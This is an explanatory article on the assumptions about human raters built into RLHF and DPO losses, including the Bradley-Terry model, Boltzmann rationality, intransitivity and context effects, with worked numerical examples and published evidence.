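# What preference-learning losses assume about how human raters make choices

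## How does a training loss come to contain a model of the rater?

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of documents. The resulting model continues documents fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. A second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Much of this phase relies on human judgement, because many requests have no correct answer that a program could check, as it could check a sum. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on post-training, gives the example of deciding which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better.

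People usually find it much easier to say which poem they prefer than to write a good one. Developers therefore show raters (the people who compare or score outputs) two responses at a time and train the model on their choices. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most model providers depend heavily on RLHF, some use a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), and providers disclose little about the process.

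Training also needs a loss to minimize, a number that measures how badly the current predictions fit the data. To build a loss from choices, a developer needs a rater model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice based on how much the rater values the outputs. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert describes it as a mathematical form that developers assume matches real judgements and then fit to data, "a useful approximation, not a law of nature."

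### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Lambert's sample prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and says that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater picks A. The training record consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

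*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic large-scale version of the procedure, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Other teams have collected more detailed answers. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the developers still reduced the grades to a binary signal for training. Without the grades, the only evidence of how much better one response is than another is how often raters choose it.

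Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers usually make it from a language model by replacing the final layer. The bridge from rewards to choices is the logistic function,

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 98% at 4. The usual rater model sets the probability of choosing A over B to $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. The same rule has a second form in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B: the log-odds equal the reward difference. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 rule for turning paired comparisons into scores. Ouyang and colleagues bring it in with half a sentence, which says that the difference in rewards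 "represents the log odds" of a labeler's preference. Their description of the loss contains no other theory of the rater.

When a rater chooses A, the loss for that comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$. The loss is small if the reward model scored A well above B, and large if it scored B higher.

Now suppose 100 raters see the pair and 75 choose A. Each vote for A raises the gap $r_A - r_B$ with a gradient equal in size to the probability the reward model gives to B, and each vote for B lowers it with a gradient equal in size to the probability given to A. These gradients cancel when the predicted probability of A is 75%, because 75 × 0.25 = 25 × 0.75. A three-to-one vote therefore produces a reward gap equal to the log-odds, log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10.

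In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The developers hold it back with a penalty. They keep a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and maximise

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference}).$$

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two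 further reasons: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

The penalty also determines how much the gap of 1.10 changes the policy's behaviour. At the optimum, the policy's odds of giving A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{1.10/\beta}$. With β = 1, the factor is 3. With β = 0.1, it is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so a policy that started with even odds almost never gives B, even though a quarter of the raters preferred it.

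### What else could produce 75%?

The figure of 1.10 came from the votes together with the logistic rule. The votes alone fit several quite different histories:

- Every rater finds A slightly better, and any one of them, asked over and over, would choose it three times in four.
- Half the raters click without reading and split evenly. The other half read both responses and all choose A.
- Three raters in four firmly prefer A, and the fourth just as firmly prefers B.
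- The raters see no difference in quality, but A is longer, and they pick the longer answer three times in four.

The loss yields the same gap in all four cases, but the gap reflects what the raters value only in the first. In the second, the careful raters all agree, and the gap understates their view. In the third, the gap reflects an average that no rater holds, and in the fourth it measures length.

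In an early paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explicitly stated what they assumed about raters. They trained simulated robots and Atari players on raters' choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They treated the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments" and used the logistic rule, but added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. They did this because people sometimes make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious, whereas under the plain rule the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward between the clips grows.

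Their correction changes the gap inferred from the same votes. If a tenth of the answers are coin flips, the remaining 90% must favour A by 70 to 20 to produce a 75% total, and the gap rises from log 3, about 1.10, to log 3.5, about 1.25. The effect is much larger for a lopsided vote. A 94% vote gives a gap of 2.75 under the plain rule and 4.49 under theirs. Because the data are identical, the difference comes only from the assumption about carelessness, and neither figure is a direct measurement of the raters.

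### DPO drops the reward model and keeps the rater model

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Its loss still contains a model of the rater, as Rafailov and colleagues show in a derivation of only a few lines.

For a given prompt, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

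Here $\pi^*(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ under the best policy and the reference model, and $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is why nobody uses the formula as it stands. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

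The Bradley-Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the logistic rule, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$, produces the DPO loss for a rater who chose A:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right).$$

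The quantity $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ replaces the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model.

The σ in that loss is the same σ as before. For the 75% vote, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by log 3, the same difference the two-stage method would produce if both worked perfectly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two approximations in standard RLHF. DPO removes the first, that a reward model fitted to limited data will generalise to new outputs, but keeps the second, that comparisons between pairs reduce to a score for each output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, also counts the Bradley-Terry link among the assumptions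 DPO inherits. A different rater model in the final step would give a different loss, and KTO, a later method, bases its rater model on prospect theory.

### Error, disagreement and bias

Random error, disagreement and systematic bias can keep a vote from being unanimous or make it favor the wrong answer. Random error varies from one answer to the next within the same rater, and collecting more answers averages it out. Disagreement is a stable difference between raters, so more answers measure the split more precisely but don't remove it. Systematic bias pushes most raters in the same direction for a reason unrelated to what the developer wants to measure, and more data only make the biased result more precise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common sources of error in preference data, including a taste for length, a taste for confident wrong answers, and raters whose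 standards drift over time.

Published agreement rates do not show how disagreement is distributed across pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That rate would result if every pair split raters about 84 to 16, or if raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Earlier work treated such disagreement as measurement error, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) collects work showing that it can also come from ambiguous wording or real differences in values.

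Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced choices reveal little about the causes of a split vote when nobody tracks which rater made each choice. If 75% of answers favor one option, the share given without any preference could be anywhere from zero to one half, and lasting disagreement between raters could explain none of the split or all of it. They propose asking the same rater again. Two different raters will disagree 37.5% of the time whatever the cause, but a rater will contradict his or her own earlier answer equally often if the cause is random error, and never if it is lasting disagreement. A "no preference" button directly measures the share of answers given without a preference.

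The paper tests this only on synthetic data, and the repeat test assumes that raters do not simply remember their first answer. The checks can also miss bias, because raters with a mild habit of picking the longer response would pass every check and look like people with a mild real preference for A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may well have a weak preference worth training on, but object that the usual models cannot tell this person from one who has no preference, or from one whose answers depend on wording and order.

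### Identification and misspecification

The problem Saravanan and colleagues describe is a failure of identification. A kind of data identifies the reward if an unlimited amount of it would single out one reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between their rewards, so the predicted choices stay the same, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy does too. Not knowing whether a vote reflects noise or a lasting split among raters is more serious, because noise calls for averaging, while a lasting split may call for giving different people different answers.

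Misspecification is a mismatch between the rater model in the loss and the way raters really choose. Votes on a single pair can't reveal it, because any split short of unanimity matches some reward gap, but votes on three outputs can. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two votes imply 90% for the third, so no set of rewards fits. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimizing the loss then gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the three pairs are equally common, the fitted probabilities are about 68%, 68% and 82%. All three are wrong, and they would change if the same pairs were collected in different proportions.

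A reward model can fit raters' choices well and still not measure what the developer thinks it measures. If raters choose purely by length, and do so in the logistic pattern, the Bradley-Terry model predicts their choices perfectly and the reward is a word count. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of the method to text, warned that success with the raters who supplied the training labels "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about".

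The main alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model differ in what they assume the rater values and where they allow for mistakes. Boltzmann rationality multiplies the reward gap by a rationality parameter, b, which Liu and colleagues write as β, the letter DPO uses for its penalty strength. All four models below assume that the rater already has a preference before being asked, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute for many value-laden questions.

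| Rater model | What the rater values | Where error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One reward per output, the same for every rater and every comparison | In the choice: chance reversals, rarer as the reward gap grows |
| Boltzmann rationality | The value of each option | In the choice: chance reversals, with b setting how rare they are |
| Reference dependence and loss aversion | Gains and losses from a reference point (z0), with a loss weighing λ times as much as an equal gain | In the valuation, before any choice, with chance reversals possible on top |
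| Limited attention | The true difference between two outputs | In perception: only a fraction of the difference, a, reaches the choice |

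## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about a choice between two responses?

The rule inside the standard loss is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option in a comparison makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around a fixed average. People choose the option that makes the stronger impression at that moment. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave every option $i$ a positive worth $u_i$ and set the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

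$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i+u_j}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater chooses response $i$ over response $j$ with probability $u_i / (u_i + u_j)$, where $u_i$ is the worth of response $i$. If the reward is $r_i = \log u_i$, this probability equals $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In 1959, Duncan Luce extended the rule from pairs to sets of any size, so that the probability of choosing an option is its worth divided by the total worth of all the options in the set.

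The classic use of the Bradley-Terry model is ranking sports teams, which play one another many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that the early RLHF papers adopted the model without explaining why human judgements should follow it as match results do. In their own account, each response has a fixed true reward, and each rater perceives that reward plus a personal error and picks the response that looks better. If the difference between a rater's two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the same one for every prompt, pair and rater, this account gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model. If the difference follows a normal distribution, it gives Thurstone's model.

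Spelled out, the assumptions are these:

- Each response to a prompt has one reward, a fixed number that does not depend on the response beside it.
- All raters share that reward, and any difference in taste between them counts as error.
- The errors do not depend on content. They are as large for two poems as for two proofs, and they do not favour long or confident answers.
- Log-odds add along a chain. The log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C.
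- Choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two figures.
- Choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of choosing A rather than B stay the same whatever else is on the menu.

The logistic rule with one reward per response implies additive log-odds and strong stochastic transitivity. Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns choices among three or more responses, so it is an assumption of Luce's extension. A developer who only shows raters two responses at a time does not need this assumption to fit a reward.

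### What two votes imply about a third

Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Each 73% corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to one, or log-odds of about 1. Log-odds add in the Bradley-Terry model, so it predicts log-odds of about 2 for A over C, even if no rater has compared them. That means odds of about 7.4 to one, or a probability of 88%. Thurstone's model, which uses a bell curve instead of a logistic curve, gives 89%, so the choice of curve hardly matters here.

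Weaker conditions only put a floor under the third vote:

| Condition | Share of votes for A over C, given 73% and 73% |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 88% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 73% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity (a majority for A over B and for B over C implies one for A over C) | at least 50% |
| A mixture of consistent rankings | at least 46% |

In a mixture of consistent rankings, every choice comes from a ranking without cycles, but different raters, or one rater on different days, may use different rankings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tests for such a mixture by checking that the share for A over B plus the share for B over C, minus the share for A over C, does not exceed 1. The 46% floor on the share for A over C is below one half, so a majority can prefer C to A even though no individual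 ranking contains a cycle.

Additivity can also fail when all the attentive raters agree. Suppose half the raters click at random and the other half follow the Bradley-Terry rule perfectly, with a reward gap of 3 between A and B and another 3 between B and C. In the pooled votes, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The order is right and strong stochastic transitivity holds, but additivity would require A to beat C about 88% of the time.

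A few cycles in the raw votes are consistent with Bradley-Terry. If three raters each judge a different pair in the 73–73–88 example, their votes form a cycle about 13% of the time by chance. Under Bradley-Terry, the two possible directions (A over B over C over A, and the reverse) are equally likely, which is equivalent to the log-odds summing to zero around the cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if this sum is zero for every cycle of comparisons.

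### Do people's preferences run in circles?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people make consistent and predictable intransitive choices under certain experimental conditions. The participants chose between lotteries, and Tversky attributed the intransitivity to some people comparing options one feature at a time and ignoring small differences.

The same habit could affect a rater of responses. Suppose A is the most pleasant to read and C the most accurate, with B in between on both counts. A rater who overlooks small differences in accuracy picks A over B and B over C, each time because the chosen response is more pleasant to read. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is too large to overlook, so the rater picks C over A, and no assignment of rewards can fit all three choices.

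The evidence for such cycles in human preferences is divided, although Raheja and Pochhi treat them as fact. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argued that violations of weak stochastic transitivity do not establish intransitive preferences, because someone whose ranking changes between occasions can also produce such violations. They showed that many of the data sets fit a mixture of consistent rankings. *Risky decision making* lists three later studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

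Other studies still find some intransitive preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of the lottery task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way a feature-by-feature model predicts. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to help separate such preferences from noise and found some in existing data that really are non-transitive. Stable cycles within one person therefore probably exist, but much of the evidence comes from options that experimenters designed to produce them, so it gives little idea how common they are among ordinary pairs of responses.

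A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's preferences are transitive. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, which goes back to Condorcet. One third of raters rank three responses A, B, C; another third rank them B, C, A; the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual votes split two to one.

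### Adding a paraphrase to the menu

Suppose a rater finds A and B equally good and chooses each half the time. If we add A′, a paraphrase of A, then under Luce's rule the rater chooses each response a third of the time, and so chooses A's content two thirds of the time. But a rater who chooses on content would still pick B about half the time, and A and A′ about a quarter of the time each. The odds of A against B would move from 1:1 to 1:2, although neither response has changed.

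The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers retold it with red and blue buses. Both versions illustrate the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two other well-known ways the available options affect choice in *DeepHalo*.

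In the attraction effect, also called the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. For example, if raters are choosing between an accurate but dry response and a lively but vague one, adding a clumsier, less accurate version of the dry response may increase votes for the original dry response. In the compromise effect, people are more likely to choose an option when it falls between two extremes, as they might with a medium-length answer between a very short one and a very long one.

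The similarity effect rules out Luce's rule but is compatible with random utility models, a broader family in which each rater picks the option with the highest value to that rater at that moment. These models can explain the effect if the errors on A and A′ are positively correlated. They cannot explain the attraction effect, because adding an option to a random utility model never increases the share of raters who choose an existing one. If the dry response rises from 50% to 60% when a similar but worse response is added, no random utility model fits, however its errors are correlated.

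The attraction effect can also reverse. *Deviations of rational choice* describes cases in which adding an inferior option makes people less likely to choose the option it resembles. Adding a small clementine to a choice between an orange and a fruit-flavoured candy bar might help the orange by drawing attention to freshness, but a clementine with crumpled skin might help the candy bar by reminding people that fruit spoils.

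These effects could enter reward training when developers split rankings of several responses into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. If a weak response made a similar one look better, that advantage would carry over into the pairs, and the loss has no term for the other responses in the ranking.

### What votes on pairs can and cannot reveal

Votes on pairs can reveal log-odds that fail to add along a chain, violations of strong stochastic transitivity, and majority cycles. The paraphrase problem in its pure form doesn't show up in these votes. If A, its paraphrase A′ and a different response B are equally good, every pair splits evenly, whether raters follow Luce's rule or choose on content. Only a choice among all three distinguishes the two accounts, because B gets a third of the votes under Luce's rule but half if raters choose on content.

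Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They use Thurstone's bell curves but allow the errors on different responses to be correlated. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of average values and correlations predict the same votes on every pair, so no amount of pairwise data can identify the right combination. Asking raters for the best of three responses is enough to identify the average values and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and unit.

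Similarity can still affect pairwise votes when the similar options differ in quality. Errors that two near-copies share cancel when a rater compares them, so the vote depends more on their real differences. In Thurstone's model, a correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies the effective quality gap by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ relative to independent errors, so a correlation of 0.47 multiplies it by 1.37. A researcher cannot identify such pairs from the pairwise votes alone, but can test for the effect if they know in advance which options are near-copies.

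### Tests on human votes

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, ran that test on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They labelled pairs of models by relationship before looking at the votes. Then they estimated how much more lopsided the votes between related models were than the Bradley-Terry model predicts with one score per model, using unrelated pairs as the baseline.

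For two versions of one model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed effects in the same direction. The main analysis drops ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the multiplier for two versions of one model falls to 1.19.

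So the rule that log-odds add along a chain fails for human votes, and in the direction that choice theory predicts for near-copies. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* also tests Arena votes for cycles and rejects the assumption that each model has a single score. These failures have little effect on model rankings, though. Correcting for models that belong to the same family left the Arena leaderboard almost unchanged, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. More flexible alternatives to Bradley-Terry, including one that allows cycles, barely improved predictions of held-out votes and did worse on pairs of models that were missing from the data used to fit them, which is some evidence that cycles are a minor problem when comparing whole models.

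It is less clear that the result carries over to reward models, which score one response to one prompt, because a model's average over many prompts can break the chain rule even if each single comparison obeys it. Bakshi and colleagues also looked at older human judgements of summaries, where some pairs were two samples from the same model. Those pairs had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion of the data alone. If 1.17 is right, a 75% vote between two such samples means a gap of 0.94 on the scale of unrelated pairs, while the standard loss treats it as 1.10. Since training data mix both kinds of pair, the loss would overstate small differences between similar responses relative to differences between unrelated ones.

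There is even less evidence from choices among more than two responses. In PRISM, a data set in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, ratings of answers from related models tended to rise and fall together, as correlated errors would produce. But only one pair of nearly identical models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, showed clear evidence that one took votes from the other. The analysis does not test for attraction or compromise effects.

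### Tests on AI judges

Developers also use language models instead of people to judge responses. We can learn little about human raters from an AI judge's consistency, but that consistency matters for any reward model trained on its judgments.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an overall intransitivity rate of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 judge. This rate is hard to interpret because random error alone can produce cycles in 13% of triples. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) accounted for such error. They asked seven open-weight models for repeated choices among jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, then compared the violations of strong stochastic transitivity with the number expected from a single ranking plus independent noise. There were more violations than expected in nearly every case,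 even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking did.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found a similar pattern in 60 sets of moral choices, 12 from each of five models. In 36 sets the majority choices fitted a single ranking, but the model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets. When they averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking that matched none of the individual sets. Data pooled from many raters could look orderly for the same reason, so a good fit to pooled votes is weak evidence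 that the fitted reward describes any one rater. Wasson and colleagues add that studies using suitable statistical models have found human choices, including moral ones, to be transitive.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested independence of irrelevant alternatives directly by giving four AI judges menus of three answers. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of the first raised the odds of choosing the second answer over the first by about 10% in choices pooled across prompts. Within individual prompts, the average shift was too small to distinguish from zero, although two of the judges showed it clearly.

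### Is a correct ordering enough?

Sun and colleagues defend the model by arguing that a developer who only wants to find the best response does not need accurate probabilities, only a reward that puts responses in the correct order. For example, squaring a set of positive rewards changes the predicted probabilities but does not change which response scores highest. They also drop the logistic curve and assume only that raters pick the truly better response at least half the time, and more often as the true gap in quality grows.

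The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one true reward shared by all raters, and that raters have no systematic bias. If raters choose a long, worse response over a short, better one more than half the time, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the worse one higher.

Sun and colleagues also examine whether the scores are trustworthy when data are so sparse. On Chatbot Arena, each model had played more than 26,000 matches on average, whereas a typical response in a reward data set appears in one comparison. Scoring $N$ separate items takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, and reward data often contain only $N/2$. A reward model can work with fewer because it predicts rewards from features of the text, so each comparison also helps it score similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that the model's predictions approach the true choice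 probabilities as data grow, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with those features and few pairs have one response that is almost certain to be chosen.

The second condition matters because a small error in estimating a lopsided vote becomes a large error in the reward. Misjudging the vote share by one percentage point shifts the reward gap by 0.04 near an even split, but by about 0.5 near 98%. The proof justifies the fitting procedure if a single reward generates the votes through the logistic rule, but it provides no evidence that people choose that way.

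In more than 12,000 training runs, a simple classifier that scored each response separately generally did better than a Bradley-Terry reward model at picking the best of 500 responses, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from other reward models with artificial logistic noise, so the runs didn't test how either method handles human errors.

The order of the rewards is enough to pick the best of 500 responses, but standard RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between rewards. The best policy under the KL penalty weights each response's reference-model probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If β = 1 and the reference model gives three responses equal probability, then with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 the policy chooses the top response 67% of the time. Rewards of 4, 1 and 0 have the same order but raise that to 94%. The size of the gaps also matters when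 training must trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another.

A Bradley-Terry fit can also rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose A beats B with 51% of the vote, A beats C with 51%, and B beats C with 99%. A majority prefers A to each of the others, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But if the pairs are equally common, the fit ranks responses by their total share of wins, and B comes first.

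Xiao and colleagues defend current practice on this point. They prove that when each pair has only one label, as in many data sets, the fitted reward ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. But this is the winner in the recorded labels, and it may not be the response most raters prefer, because a single label on a 51% pair is close to a coin flip. For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing the labels with the majority verdict before fitting, which would rank A first here but makes a 51% majority count as much as a 99% one.

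Rewards for different prompts can't be compared, even when the model fits perfectly, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A reward of 3 for a response to one prompt and 1 for a response to another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note that adding the same random amount to every option also changes no choice, so the data can't reveal a good mood that makes a rater value all responses more by the same amount.

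Comparing responses to different prompts would put their scores on the same scale. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated raters and got better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. A human rater would have to decide, for example, whether a poem about a goldfish answers its prompt better than an explanation of why the sky is blue answers its own.

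## What does Boltzmann rationality assume, and what does the rater judge?

The Bradley-Terry model has no setting for how carefully a rater chooses. Boltzmann rationality, which borrows its form from physics, adds one. The probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{b v_i}}{\sum_j e^{b v_j}},$$

where $v_i$ is what option $i$ is worth to the person choosing, the sum runs over every option on offer, and $b$ is the rationality parameter. If b is 0, every option is equally likely, however good or bad it is. As b grows, the best option takes a larger and larger share of the choices.

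With only two options, we can divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{b v_A}$, which leaves

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(v_A-v_B)}} = \sigma\big(b(v_A-v_B)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the value gap multiplied by b. If A is worth 1 more than B, a person chooses A 62% of the time at b = 0.5, 73% at b = 1 and 99% at b = 5.

For larger sets, the formula is Luce's rule with $e^{bv}$ as each option's worth, so adding a paraphrase of an option causes the same problem as before. Researchers use it anyway, partly because it covers many kinds of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) applies it to comparisons, demonstrations (where a person chooses each move from all the possible moves) and emergency stops (where a person watching a robot chooses when to stop it).

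### Why choices cannot separate b from the size of the reward

Choices reveal only the product of b and the value gap. A 75% vote means the product is 1.10, which could be a gap of 1.10 with b = 1, a gap of 0.22 with b = 5, or a gap of 11 with b = 0.1. Doubling every reward and halving b leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so more votes can't separate the two. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) leaves b out of most of its formulas for this reason.

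Adjusting the penalty strength β can make up for a wrong guess about b. The trained policy's odds depend on the inferred gap divided by β, and the inferred gap is the log-odds of the vote divided by b, so only the product bβ matters. A developer who assumes b = 5 and sets β to 0.1 gets the same policy as one who assumes b = 1 and sets β to 0.5. In both cases, a 75% vote multiplies the odds by 9.

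This works only if b is the same for every comparison. Suppose one poem is better than another by 1, and one proof is better than another by 1, but raters judge poems with b = 3 and proofs with b = 1. The better poem gets 95% of the votes and the better proof gets 73%, so fitting a loss with a single b gives a gap three times as large for the poems. Adjusting β can't fix that, because it rescales both gaps by the same factor.

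If raters judge the same pairs by the same values, we can compare their b from their votes. A rater whose log-odds are always five times another's has five times the b. Finding b itself requires knowing the values from some other source. In a calibration phase, Ghosal and colleagues tell people what reward to pursue, collect their answers, and pick the b that makes those answers most likely. They describe this as a simple way to study the question and accept that it may be hard in practice. It would be especially hard for poems, because there is no known scale of poem quality to give the raters.

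### Two arguments for the exponential

The first argument uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose we know only what a person's choices are worth on average. The Boltzmann formula, with b set to match that average, gives the most spread-out probabilities consistent with it. For example, suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person's choices are worth 1.575 on average. That person might take the best option 79% of the time and the worst one otherwise, or might take only the top two. Boltzmann rationality gives 67%, 24% and 9%, which assumes no pattern beyond the average.

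This is advice for a modeller who knows very little. It is not evidence that people choose this way. A modeller who knew that raters favour long answers would have to include that fact, which would change the formula.

The second argument treats thinking as costly. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a version of it by Ortega and Braun. A person starts with some initial tendency to pick each option, $p_0$, and can spend effort to move to better choice probabilities, $p$. If the cost of the effort is the KL divergence between the two, the person maximises

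$$\sum_i p_i v_i - \frac{1}{b}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0),$$

and the best achievable probabilities are proportional to $p_0(i)\,e^{b v_i}$. Someone who starts out indifferent between the options therefore follows the Boltzmann formula exactly. This is the same mathematics as the last stage of RLHF, with $1/b$ in place of β and the person's initial tendencies in place of the reference model.

On this account, b should fall when responses are harder to check or raters have less time. Suppose a rater leans 60 to 40 towards the longer response before reading either. The account then predicts that the log-odds of choosing it are b times the value gap plus log(60/40), which is about 0.41. If the two responses are equally good, the longer one still gets 60% of the votes, and training with the standard loss gives it a reward 0.41 higher. The account therefore supports plain Boltzmann rationality only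 for raters who start out indifferent.

### People repeat their mistakes

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) make the main objection to Boltzmann rationality, which is that people tend to err in the same direction repeatedly, while the formula treats each error as independent of the others. In their example, a commuter has three routes to work, of which B is the shortest, but takes route A four days in a row. If we already know that the commuter wants to arrive quickly, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because past choices don't affect its predictions.

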